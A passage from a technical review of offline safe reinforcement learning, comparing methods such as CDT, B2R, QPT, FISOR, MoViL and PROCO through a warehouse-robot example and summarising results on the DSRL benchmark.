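Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step has an unusual outcome, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha_F$ is the share of recorded episodes that reached both targets, taken from the starting state where that share is smallest. If outcomes never vary, the gap is zero for any pair of targets that the log contains. If the pair is absent, $\alpha_F$ is zero and there is no bound. Between these extremes the bound is too loose to certify anything. With 200 steps, one unusual outcome per thousand steps and a pair found in 1 per cent of episodes, it is 4,080 times the constant. The inequality for cost, as printed, also limits only how far the policy's cost can fall below its target,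 whereas safety requires a limit on how far the cost can exceed the target.

### One budget for every safe episode

A run with a cost of 3 is perfectly acceptable under a limit of 10, but CDT stores it under the label 3. If an engineer requests a cost of 10, the network relies mainly on runs that cost about 10, which may be scarce and leave no margin for error. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blame this exact matching for many of CDT's violations. Their method, B2R, deletes the episodes that exceed the limit $l$ and raises the cost labels of the rest so that every episode starts at the limit:

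$$C'_t=C_t+\big(l-C(\tau)\big).$$

The run with a cost of 3 now starts at 10 and ends with 7 left over.

Since $C_t$ is the episode's total cost minus the cost so far, this change makes $C'_t$ the limit minus the cost so far. The label no longer depends on costs later in the episode, and the program can compute the same quantity when the robot runs. B2R is therefore close to BC-Safe with two extra inputs, a target return and the remaining budget.

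The filter reduces the problem of luck but doesn't solve it, because lucky fast runs still pass. In the corner example they make up 23 per cent of the remaining runs, so plain cloning would have an expected cost of 9.4, just within the limit. But a target return of 15 still selects only the lucky fast runs, which brings the expected cost back to 14.

Su and colleagues removed one component at a time on nine tasks. Without the shifted labels, costs rose on nearly all tasks and often exceeded the limit, while rewards stayed the same. Without the filter, costs also rose and varied more between training runs. The third component, which encodes how far apart two steps are, clearly helped on some tasks. They also tried other ways of raising the labels to the limit, such as multiplying them or spreading the difference over random steps. All worked better than leaving the labels unchanged, and the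 plain shift gave the best balance of reward and cost.

Su and colleagues tested on four tasks whether requesting a lower cost from CDT would make it as safe as B2R. On mediummean, a driving task, reducing the target to 70 per cent of the limit lowered CDT's cost only from 1.92 times the limit to 1.85, while B2R's was 0.63. So the target had little effect on the policy's behaviour on that task. On the other three tasks, CDT was already safe at the full target, so they are a weak test of whether lowering it helps.

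B2R depends on having enough safe episodes. It stayed within the cost limit of 10 on three of four tasks with a fifth of the safe episodes, and on two with a twentieth. But on mediummean, its cost was 2.57 times the limit with a fifth and 0.33 times the limit with a twentieth, which suggests that three training runs per setting were too few.

The proof of the accompanying safety theorem establishes a weaker guarantee than the theorem states. The theorem assumes that the policy's planned cost is below the limit by half of a chosen margin and that prediction errors are small. It states that the true cost then stays below the limit, but the proof shows only that the true cost is likely to stay below the limit plus half the margin.

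B2R builds one limit into its labels, so unlike CDT, it cannot change the limit later. Su and colleagues partly restore this ability by relabelling a separate copy of the log for each of several limits and training one network on all the copies. In a trial on three tasks with limits of 10, 20 and 40, this network did about as well as networks trained for a single limit.

### Whole episodes or joined pieces

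The main objection to deletion also applies to filtering. If a run crosses the hall quickly and crashes at the corner, B2R deletes it. CDT keeps it, but labels its steps in the hall with the high cost of the later crash. If an engineer requests a fast run with a low cost, no episode matches the request, and CDT's artificial examples steer the policy towards the best single safe run, which is slow throughout. Su and colleagues' theory does not cover joining episodes.

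A critic can stitch the fast hall from one run to a careful corner from another, but its value for the hall then depends on its estimate for the corner, so an error in that estimate spreads back to the hall. CDT's labels are sums of recorded numbers, so they have no extrapolation error, although they can reflect luck rather than skill.

Which weakness matters more depends on the log. If the log contains whole runs that are both fast and safe, a sequence model can copy them and avoid the risks of using a critic. The warehouse log has no such runs, so a critic could help its owner more, though a bad critic could also do more harm.

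### Bringing the critics back

Two methods from 2026 combine a sequence model with critics. RCDT, the method of Bai and colleagues, makes three additions to CDT. The first is a weight on each episode,

$$W=\exp(a\,R)\;\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(b\,(c_{\lim}-C)\big),$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the episode's totals and $c_{\lim}$ is a reference cost. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $a=0.1$, $b=0.5$ and a reference cost of 10, a run with a return of 12 and a cost of 8 has a weight of 2.4, and a run with 15 and 14 has a weight of 0.5. The unsafe run still contributes something, which filtering would not allow. A lucky fast run with 15 and 0 has a weight of 4.5, so the weights reward luck as well.

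The other two additions, a reward critic and a cost critic, can correct for luck. The reward critic pushes the policy towards valuable actions, and the cost critic pushes it away from those with high estimated costs, with an adjustable weight like a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the average estimated cost is above a level fixed before training. A fixed level is poorly suited to a limit that can change after training, because a policy with a target cost of 40 has learned under the same penalty as one with a target of 10. Bai and colleagues treat the fixed level as a rough guide for training and use the target cost as the limit.

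One RCDT policy per task, tested under three cost limits, had lower average costs than CDT in all three groups of benchmark tasks. On the driving tasks, its average reward was 0.69, compared with 0.40 for CDT. CDT lacks all three of RCDT's additions, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Averaging over the three limits can also hide a violation. For example, a policy with costs of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 times the respective limits averages 0.93, even though it exceeds the first limit.

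Hu and colleagues' Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) is trained with an imitation objective plus a bonus for high reward and a penalty for high cost, both estimated by critics. When the robot runs, the program feeds the network many target pairs and uses the critics again to choose among the resulting actions. It discards each action whose estimated future cost exceeds its remaining cost target, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. At the corner, different targets might produce turns A and B. With a remaining cost target of 10, the cost critic would rule out B, even if some fast runs were safe by luck. Because the program tries many targets, the engineer no longer has to guess which return to request.

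Hu and colleagues tested the parts on HopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot must respect a speed limit, and on harddense, a difficult driving task in heavy traffic. Costs are multiples of the limit:

| Version | Hopper reward | Hopper cost | Driving reward | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model with CDT's artificial examples | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| With the reward critic in training | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
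| With the cost critic in training | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| With both in training | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| With both, and choosing actions by critic | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

On Hopper, using only the reward critic brought the policy's cost close to the limit, while using only the cost critic made the policy safe but left it with little reward. Using both improved reward and reduced cost, and choosing actions with the critics improved both further. On the driving task, the gain from choosing actions this way was within the variation between training runs. The researchers chose these two tasks partly because QPT had outperformed other methods on them by a large margin, so the gains elsewhere are probably smaller. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of stitching, because critics can raise reward just by favouring the better recorded actions.

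QPT met the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, but Hu and colleagues ran several configurations of each method and reported the one with the best test results. A warehouse owner would have to let the robot drive under each configuration to choose one this way. QPT's check on actions also compares a discounted estimate of future cost with an undiscounted target, so it can accept actions whose costs come late.

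### Generating the missing episodes

If the log lacks runs that are both fast and safe, a program could try to generate some. OASIS, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a diffusion model on the log to generate driving data to match a chosen return and cost. The engineer chooses a high return and a cost within the limit, then trains a policy on the generated data with an ordinary offline algorithm. Bai and colleagues describe this as shifting the data towards low cost and high return. The critics then get more examples of the behaviour the policy should learn, which may have been rare in the original log.

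Unlike recorded data, generated data can contain physically impossible transitions. Suppose the model joins the fast hall to the slow corner by dropping the robot's speed from three metres per second to one in a single step, faster than any real robot can brake. A cost critic trained on this step learns that entering the corner at full speed is harmless. The step's cost label may also be wrong, because it comes from a model rather than a measurement. Caution about unfamiliar actions offers little protection here, because the generated data makes the impossible manoeuvre look familiar.

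Hu and colleagues compared BCQ-Lag trained on data generated by OASIS with BCQ-Lag on its own, and found both large gains and large losses. On HalfCheetah with a speed limit, the generated data cut the cost from 57 times the limit to 0.25 times the limit. On CarCircle2, where a car must circle within boundaries, it raised the cost from 8 times the limit to 31 times. On all nine driving tasks, the policy trained on generated data was safe but earned almost no reward. It is unclear from these scores whether the generated data or the settings caused the failures. Su and colleagues report safe results for OASIS on DroneRun and CarCircle, where it broke the limit in Hu and colleagues' tests, but the two groups used different cost limits.

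### When nobody recorded the cost

All of these methods need a recorded cost for every step. A warehouse may instead have only a year of driving records and a supervisor who can pick out some bad runs. *OSIL* starts from a small set of runs marked as bad, called non-preferred, and a large set of unmarked runs with high returns and varying costs.

It first trains a cost model that assigns each step a number between 0 and 1. The training compares pairs of runs, one marked ($N$) and one unmarked ($U$). If the model's discounted totals for them are $C(N)$ and $C(U)$, it predicts that the marked run is worse with probability

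$$\frac{e^{C(N)}}{e^{C(N)}+e^{C(U)}},$$

and training raises this probability. For totals of 3 and 1 it is 0.88. Some unmarked runs are as dangerous as the marked ones, so some comparisons teach the model something false. The method relies on unmarked runs being safer on average.

A second training term gives nearby steps of a run similar internal representations. Removing it raised the policy's cost across six benchmark tasks without improving the return. One likely reason is that comparing whole runs reveals little about which steps were dangerous.

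The method trains a cost critic on the inferred costs and trains the policy to clone the unmarked runs, with a penalty for actions that the critic estimates have a high cost. The penalty grows when the policy's first actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones. The method needs no reward critic because it assumes that the unmarked runs earn high returns. The warehouse's slow runs would break that assumption, and cloning them would make the robot slow.

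On the six tasks, the resulting policies were about as safe as a CDT trained with the true rewards and costs. On PointCircle2, a navigation task, performance declined gradually as the number of marked runs was reduced from 50 to 5, since fewer runs include fewer kinds of danger.

The inferred cost has no unit. The comparisons depend only on the difference between two totals, so a total of 3 doesn't mean three contacts, and the owner can't convert a limit of ten contacts to the model's scale. The formula that trains the policy therefore uses a weight on the penalty instead of a cost limit. Without recorded costs, the owner can't tell from the log which weight would keep the robot within ten contacts.

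## How can a policy be trained to avoid violations at every step?

A policy can meet a limit on average cost even if a few of its runs contain severe violations. A limit of zero would rule out every violation, but a learned cost critic almost never returns exactly zero, even for a safe action. The algorithm therefore needs a tolerance, and it treats a safe state as dangerous whenever the estimated cost exceeds that tolerance. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures a run by its worst step instead of by the sum of its costs.

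### The worst moment on the path

Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ violates the constraint, and zero or negative if it doesn't. The feasible value of a state is the worst violation on the path ahead under the policy that keeps it lowest:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{t\ge0}\;h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

A state is feasible if this value is zero or below, and all such states make up the feasible region. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for computing which states a system can be kept out of.

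Suppose the robot drives down a corridor with a pallet at the far end. It needs two steps to stop from full speed. Let $h$ be 1 at the pallet and −1 everywhere else. The values follow by working backwards from the pallet with $V_h^*(s)=\max\{h(s),\,\min_a V_h^*(s')\}$:

| State | $h$ now | Best available next state | Feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the pallet | 1 | none better | 1 |
| Near the pallet, fast | −1 | at the pallet, whatever the robot does | 1 |
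| Near the pallet, slow | −1 | stopped | −1 |
| Far from the pallet, fast | −1 | near and slow, by braking | −1 |

In the second row, the robot can't avoid the hazard. This state has a recorded cost of zero, but its feasible value equals that of the collision. The far state is feasible, but only braking keeps the robot in a feasible state. Braking has a value of −1, and keeping speed has a value of 1.

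### Learning the region from a log

FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates these values from recorded steps. The backward rule isn't enough by itself, because a constant larger than every $h$ also satisfies it. Tayal and colleagues point out the same flaw in an equivalent rule. FISOR therefore mixes in a little of the present state's $h$:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}.$$

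The benchmark logs contain costs but no $h$, so FISOR sets $h$ to −1 for safe states and 25 for violations. A state from which a violation is unavoidable in $k$ steps then has a value of $26\gamma^k-1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this value stays positive for up to 324 steps. If FISOR used 1 instead of 25, the value would stay positive for only 68 steps, and FISOR would rate states as safe when an unavoidable violation was further away than that.

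Taking the minimum over all actions would include actions that are not in the dataset, so FISOR fits $V_h$ with a reversed expectile loss, which pulls it towards the lowest values among the recorded actions. The fitted value still depends on how common the safe action is. Suppose half the recorded runs brake at the far point of the corridor, which has a value of −1, and half keep their speed, which has a value of about 24.5. With FISOR's setting of $\tau=0.9$, the fitted value is about 1.5, so FISOR would rate the state infeasible although braking is safe. At least about 73 per cent of the recorded runs would have to brake there for FISOR to rate the state feasible.

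### One rule inside the region, another outside

FISOR also trains a reward critic by implicit Q-learning, independently of the feasible values. The policy then imitates the recorded actions with weights

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\big(\alpha_1A_r(s,a)\big)\;\mathbb{1}\big(Q_h(s,a)\le0\big)&\text{if }V_h(s)\le0,\\[2pt]\exp\!\big(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)\big)&\text{if }V_h(s)>0,\end{cases}$$

where $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ compare an action with the fitted value of its state. Inside the region, actions that lead out of it get no weight, and reward decides among the rest. Outside, reward plays no part and the lowest expected violation decides. At the far point that FISOR wrongly rates infeasible, this second rule gives nearly all the weight to braking, so the mistake costs some reward but no safety.

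A single bell curve is a poor representation of the policy because the policy's behaviour has to change abruptly at the region's edge. FISOR uses a diffusion model and multiplies its training error on each recorded action by $w$. Zheng and colleagues prove that this weighting produces the weighted distribution without a separate network to steer the sampling. When the robot runs, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

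The rule outside the region is an offline form of recovery. Where an online system might hand control to a separate recovery policy, FISOR learns both behaviours from the log in one network. With only two levels of $h$, the rule can't distinguish a graze from a crash, but it favours later collisions over earlier ones. An action that delays an unavoidable collision from one step to five gets about 160 times the weight. If the estimate was too pessimistic, the delay may give the robot time to reach a state from which it can escape. Once the robot is touching the shelf, however, the update gives every action a value of 25, so the policy just imitates the log.

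### Testing FISOR's parts

Zheng and colleagues removed the rule for infeasible states in one test and replaced the diffusion model with a bell curve in another. Both tests used six tasks in which a car moves among hazards. The costs are multiples of a limit of 10:

| Task | FISOR | No rule for infeasible states | Bell-curve policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
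| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

With each change, the policies exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The first result is more informative because a policy that never left the feasible region would not need the missing rule. Evidently, either these policies often leave the feasible region or FISOR often rates feasible states as infeasible.

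A third test, on eight other tasks, replaced the feasible value with an ordinary cost value. Reward fell on all eight (on CarRun, from 0.73 to −0.33), and the policy exceeded the limit on two. This fits the argument that, with a zero limit, small errors in the cost value make much of the safe region look dangerous.

Training the parts separately also seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues adapted an online method that uses the same kind of feasible value but trains it together with the policy and a Lagrange multiplier. On those eight tasks, the adapted method's average cost was 17 times the limit, compared with 0.10 times for FISOR. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to separate training alone.

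FISOR kept its average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks in the main experiment, with the same settings throughout. But the method is designed to avoid violations entirely, and its average cost was zero, to two decimal places, on only seven tasks. On CarPush2 it was nearly 9 per episode.

### Sets instead of values

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (MoViL) drops the numerical scale, on which discounting shrinks distant danger and small errors can flip a sign. It asks for a yes or no at each horizon. Let $K_0$ contain every state without a violation. Each later set keeps only the states with a way to stay in the set before:

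$$K_{k+1}=\{s\in K_k:\text{ some action leads from }s\text{ into }K_k\}.$$

In the corridor, $K_0$ leaves out the pallet, $K_1$ also leaves out the near, fast state, and all later sets equal $K_1$. In general, the sets shrink towards the feasible region.

MoViL trains one classifier per horizon. A recorded step is a positive example if it had no violation and ended in the previous horizon's set. A state stays in the set if the classifier estimates that at least 10% of the examples there are positive, so the far point of the corridor stays in even when only half the runs brake. Wrongly excluding a state can cause the states before it to be excluded too, so MoViL also keeps any recorded state that is followed in the log by enough safe steps.

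The researchers checked the learned region using a simulated car that moves at constant speed around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve numerically on a grid. MoViL wrongly excluded 0.62 per cent of the safe states, and FISOR excluded 5.52 per cent. However, MoViL accepted 0.42 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while FISOR accepted none. MoViL's map is more accurate overall, but FISOR made only cautious errors, which are preferable under a hard constraint.

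MoViL's driving policy is cloned from high-reward, low-cost episodes. A second pair of classifiers checks each action the policy proposes. If an action's estimated chance of staying in the safe set is below 0.99, MoViL instead takes the candidate with the lowest cost predicted by a cost critic. On eight tasks, the clone by itself had an average cost close to the limit. Always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost reduced both cost and reward. The full method, which uses the cost critic only when the check fails, had the lowest cost of the three.

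The learned sets provably contain no unsafe states if actions have fixed outcomes and the classifier never overestimates the share of positive examples by as much as the threshold, here one in ten. Both conditions can fail in a warehouse. For example, if people step into an aisle at random and every action there leads to a collision half the time, half the examples are still positive, so the aisle stays in the set.

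### Gentler updates and a separate filter

FISOR's weights are exponential, which magnifies errors in the critics. With its setting of $\alpha_1=3$, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20. FOCAL, a method by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's feasible values but changes how the policy learns from them. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder to reproduce recorded actions. In each state, one critic also pushes the policy slightly, towards higher reward if the state is rated feasible and towards lower violation otherwise. FOCAL skips recorded actions that look unsafe in a feasible state.

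With the exponential weights restored and the rest of FOCAL unchanged, the cost rose above the limit at several points during training on both tasks tested. FOCAL also runs faster than FISOR because it generates an action in one pass. On a simulated walker, 1,000 steps took 1.4 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 with FISOR.

FOCAL samples its 16 candidate actions more narrowly as the feasible value approaches zero, so that the robot behaves more predictably near danger. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those rated feasible. On CarGoal1, this variable spread had a cost of 0.80 times the limit, while three fixed spreads had costs between 1.36 and 1.63. But narrower sampling isn't always safer. On DroneRun, the narrowest fixed spread had the highest cost, perhaps because it left fewer distinct actions to choose from.

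Tayal and colleagues separate safety from the task altogether. V-OCBF learns a barrier function $B$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, so it is roughly a feasible value with its sign reversed. It too uses an expectile to avoid evaluating unlogged actions. When the robot runs, a filter makes the smallest change to the proposed command $u_{\text{ref}}$ that satisfies a safety condition:

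$$\min_u\|u-u_{\text{ref}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot B(x,u)+\kappa\big(B(x)\big)\ge0.$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under the command, and $\kappa$ sets how fast $B$ may fall. Suppose the robot controls its speed directly, $B$ is its distance from a wall minus half a metre, and $\kappa(B)=B$ per second. At 1.5 metres from the wall, $B$ is 1 metre, so the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The filter reduces a command of 3 metres per second to 1 and leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged.

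The owner could change the driving policy without retraining such a filter. But computing $\dot B$ requires a model of how the robot responds to commands, so the filter can let a dangerous command through if that model is wrong, even if $B$ is right. The accompanying proof covers one step at a time and assumes no learning errors.

### Carrying a budget

A hard constraint is unnecessary in a warehouse where a few light contacts are acceptable. Brahmanage and Kumar extend reachability to limits above zero by replacing the worst violation with the lowest achievable future cost, $Q_C^*(s,a)$. An action is allowed if this cost does not exceed the remaining budget $\delta$.

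Training has three stages. The program first learns $Q_C^*$ and the matching state value $V_C^*$ from the log with an ordinary offline algorithm that minimises cost and ignores reward. It then adds a budget to each recorded step, drawn at random between that action's $Q_C^*$ and the largest possible cost, and computes the budget for the next state. Finally, it trains a reward-maximising offline algorithm on states that include these budgets.

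If the slow turn A needs a budget of at least 8 and the fast turn B needs at least 14, the training data for a budget of 10 contains only A. B still appears in the data for budgets of 14 or more, so the method deletes no recorded steps, and one policy can work with many limits. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier, and its safety estimate does not depend on the policy being trained.

Updating the budget is simple if actions have fixed outcomes: subtract the cost just incurred and adjust for the discount. Chance makes this fail. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 and takes an action that costs nothing now. It then finds either a clear aisle, with a lowest future cost of 2, or a crowded one, with a lowest future cost of 14. The two are equally likely, so the action's $Q_C^*$ is 8 (ignoring the discount) and the program allows it. In the crowded aisle, a budget of 10 then permits no action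 at all. Brahmanage and Kumar instead use

$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

which passes on the unused part of the budget. The robot gets a budget of 4 in the clear aisle and 16 in the crowded one.

Some action now always fits the budget, and the two budgets still average 10. However, the guarantee holds only on average, even with perfect values, so half of these runs may incur a cost of 16. The method therefore doesn't prevent rare but severe violations. On PointButton1, a navigation task, its average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Some results must have exceeded the limit, because they couldn't vary that much if they had all met it.

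In a grid world with a known best policy, the method stayed within the limit and earned slightly less reward than that policy. The gap shrank as the environment became less random. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained it on recorded ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. It completed 88 per cent of the voyages, compared with 73 per cent for CAPS, the next best method. Its rate of close encounters was 0.26, slightly below the 0.30 of the recorded ships. CAPS and two other methods had lower rates but completed fewer voyages.

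### When the log has almost no violations

Feasible values spread backwards from recorded violations. If a log contains no violations, for instance because a supervisor always halts the robot in time, every $h$ is −1, and so is every feasible value. FISOR produced no safe policies from such logs.

PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, simulates the violations missing from the log. It trains several models on the log to predict the next state. A large language model turns a verbal description of the constraint, such as "the robot must not touch a pallet", into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. If the owner has a few real violations, at most 100 steps, the program must label all of them correctly. The share of the safe log that it flags as unsafe must also fall within a preset range. If the program fails either test, the language model gets the results and tries again.

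PROCO then runs the policy in the learned models from recorded states, with some random noise, and keeps the simulated runs that reach a violation. For these runs, the update uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts. This lets the feasible value spread back from simulated collisions to the recorded states that lead up to them.

The instructions ask for a labelling rule stricter than the real constraint, so that danger begins earlier and the models have fewer steps to predict. Xue and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the learned value of an infeasible state that is $t$ steps from a violation:

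$$Q_h(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min}+\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)]-\gamma^t\,t\,K\delta.$$

In this formula $\delta$ measures the model error and $K$ converts it to the scale of $h$. Suppose $K\delta=2$, $\gamma=0.99$, and $h$ is −1 for safe states and 25 for violations. Five steps before a certain violation, the bound is about 14, so the method is guaranteed to detect the danger. Fifteen steps before, the bound is about −4, and the method may miss it. If the last half metre before the pallet also counts as a violation, the violation starts fewer steps away, which could make the bound positive in the second case too.

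Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to existing algorithms improved their safety by more than 400 per cent on logs with few or no violations. This suggests that a description of the constraint can replace some of the information in unsafe records about where danger begins, but it doesn't show how the robot moves in unsafe situations. If the supervisor always steps in, the log has no step in which the robot keeps its speed next to a pallet, and the models have to extrapolate what happens there. The rule also depends on which parts of the state are recorded, since no program can label contact with a pallet if the log omits the robot's distance from it.

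### How far to trust a worst-case value

In these methods, "worst" means the worst moment in time. When outcomes are random, FISOR's update still averages over them. If an action leads to a collision with probability $p$ and to safety otherwise, its value is close to $25p-(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ below about 4 per cent. A robot that accepts a risk of 3.8 per cent at each of 20 corners would hit something in more than half of its runs. Raising the value for violations above 25 would lower the accepted risk, but the reversed expectile would then wrongly rate even more states as infeasible. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be difficult for FISOR.

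The estimates also depend on which states the log covers. Zheng and colleagues say FISOR's remaining violations arise partly because training can enforce the constraint only in recorded states, while the finished policy may visit others. The choice among candidate actions adds to the problem. FISOR takes the action with the lowest of 16 estimates, which favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. FOCAL takes the most rewarding action that passes the check, so it is likely to choose a fast turn that was wrongly approved. Keswani and colleagues found that their critic rated some unsafe actions as feasible, and they claim no guarantee for individual states.

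When Zheng and colleagues cut the dataset to a tenth of its size, FISOR still met the cost limits, while the competing methods they tested did not. On three tasks, MoViL's safety classifiers worked about as well with a quarter of the data. But a smaller dataset can still contain every kind of situation, including violations, so these tests may not show how the methods perform when some kinds are missing. FISOR's results also vary between research groups. On easydense, a driving task, its average cost per episode was about 1.3 in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and 12.6 in the MoViL experiments.

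No learning method can detect a danger that is absent from the log. If the robot passed a corner safely in all 300 recorded runs, and the runs were independent, the log is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The learned feasible value of that corner would still be −1.

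## What do the benchmarks show?

Most of the scores in the preceding sections come from one benchmark, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023 and described more fully in a 2024 journal article. Two software libraries accompany it. FSRL contains the online algorithms that trained the policies for collecting data, and OSRL contains implementations of the offline methods that researchers compare.

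### How the benchmark works

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21. In 16 of these, a simple point robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym adds eight shorter tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs along a corridor or circles inside a safe zone. MetaDrive adds nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic and assign costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

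For the first two simulators, Liu and colleagues trained policies under changing cost limits and kept the policies' actions fairly random to vary the logs. The driving logs come from a rule-based driver model set to different levels of aggressiveness. Each task has between 651 and 5,728 episodes.

A cost-reward plot shows each episode in a log as a dot, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. The warehouse robot's slow runs would lie at the lower left and its fast runs at the upper right. The upper left, where runs are both fast and safe, would be empty. In the Bullet and speed-limit tasks, the best reward tends to rise with cost. The goal, button and push tasks show no clear rise because every episode starts from a random position. Some episodes begin with an unobstructed path to the goal, so a high reward at no cost may be due to luck.

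A density filter removes some of the episodes from crowded areas of the plot. The log still covers a wide range of outcomes, but its proportions no longer match how often those outcomes occurred. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs are safe and nearly alike, and the filter keeps 100 of them and all 100 crashes, which are more varied. Crashes then make up half of the log instead of a tenth. This matters for methods such as FISOR, whose estimates depend on how common an action is in the log.

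The benchmark has two scores:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{l}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average total reward and cost per episode, without discounting, and $l$ is the cost limit. The lowest and highest recorded rewards for the task are $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If recorded rewards run from 200 to 1,200, a policy that averages 700 has a reward score of 0.5. The highest recorded reward may come from an episode that broke the limit, so even the best safe policy may score well below 1. A policy counts as safe if its cost score is at most 1. With a limit of 20, a policy with an average cost of 25 has a cost score of 1.25, so it counts as unsafe.

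### The first results

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods under three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. They trained each method three times per limit and ran each policy for 20 episodes, so every score for a task averages 180 episodes. The first version of the work, from 2023, gave averages over 23 tasks. The journal version extended them to all 38, with these results for reward and cost:

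| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

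Only BC-Safe, which clones the safe episodes, had an average cost within the limit in all three simulators. It met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with 21 for CDT, the transformer that takes a target return and cost. But CDT earned clearly more reward than BC-Safe in every simulator.

On the two car button tasks, CPQ's costs were 9.66 and 12.51 times the limit. On the driving tasks it had almost no cost, but its reward was negative, which means that it earned less than the worst recorded episode, perhaps because the car hardly moved.

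In CarButton1, the first of the button tasks, the highest-cost episode in the dataset had a cost of 250. A policy with a cost of 250 in every episode would score 12.5, 6.25 and 3.1 under the three limits, an average of 7.3. CPQ scored 9.66, so under at least one limit its average cost must have exceeded that of the worst recorded episode. The same is true of the second button task. CPQ's penalty on unfamiliar actions evidently failed to prevent this.

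Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to cost critics that underestimate the cost on some tasks and overestimate it on others. The scores fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure the critics' errors directly. They also found that task design affects the results. CPQ's cost was 0.33 times the limit on Bullet's CarCircle and 2.29 times the limit on Safety-Gymnasium's CarCircle1, although the two tasks are defined almost identically. The researchers suggest that the Bullet version is easier to learn because its episodes have fewer steps, each covering more time.

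### Thinning and falsifying the logs

Liu and colleagues also retrained the methods on logs with different numbers of episodes. Most methods had lower costs with more data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT performed well with little.

The researchers also removed particular kinds of episodes, since thinning a log evenly leaves some of every kind. In one test they deleted the high-reward episodes from the lower-cost half of the log. The remaining safe episodes earned little reward, and the highest rewards came with high costs, as in the warehouse log. On the Bullet tasks, policies trained on these "tempting" logs usually had higher rewards and higher costs. The warehouse owner should therefore expect more violations than the standard scores suggest. Deleting the high-reward episodes from the higher-cost half instead tended to make the policies safer.

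In a third experiment, the researchers disguised unsafe episodes as safe ones by changing the totals of 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the high-cost episodes to a high reward and a cost below the limit. A broken contact sensor could have a similar effect on the warehouse log, since fast runs with collisions would look like fast, clean runs. Several methods did much worse on the altered logs. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ earned much less reward and its costs rose. Its penalty on unfamiliar actions doesn't protect against this kind of corruption, because the disguised actions are in the log.

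Someone could also plant misleading episodes deliberately, which researchers call poisoning the data. *Safe-RULE* (2026) addresses how to remove the influence of poisoned data.

### Scores in late 2026

By late 2026, several methods had met the limit on every task in their own papers. QPT, the transformer with added critics, and CORSDICE, which reweights the log, each met it on all 38 tasks, FOCAL on all 26, and MoViL on all 17. The methods can't be ranked by these counts because the papers use different tasks and limits.

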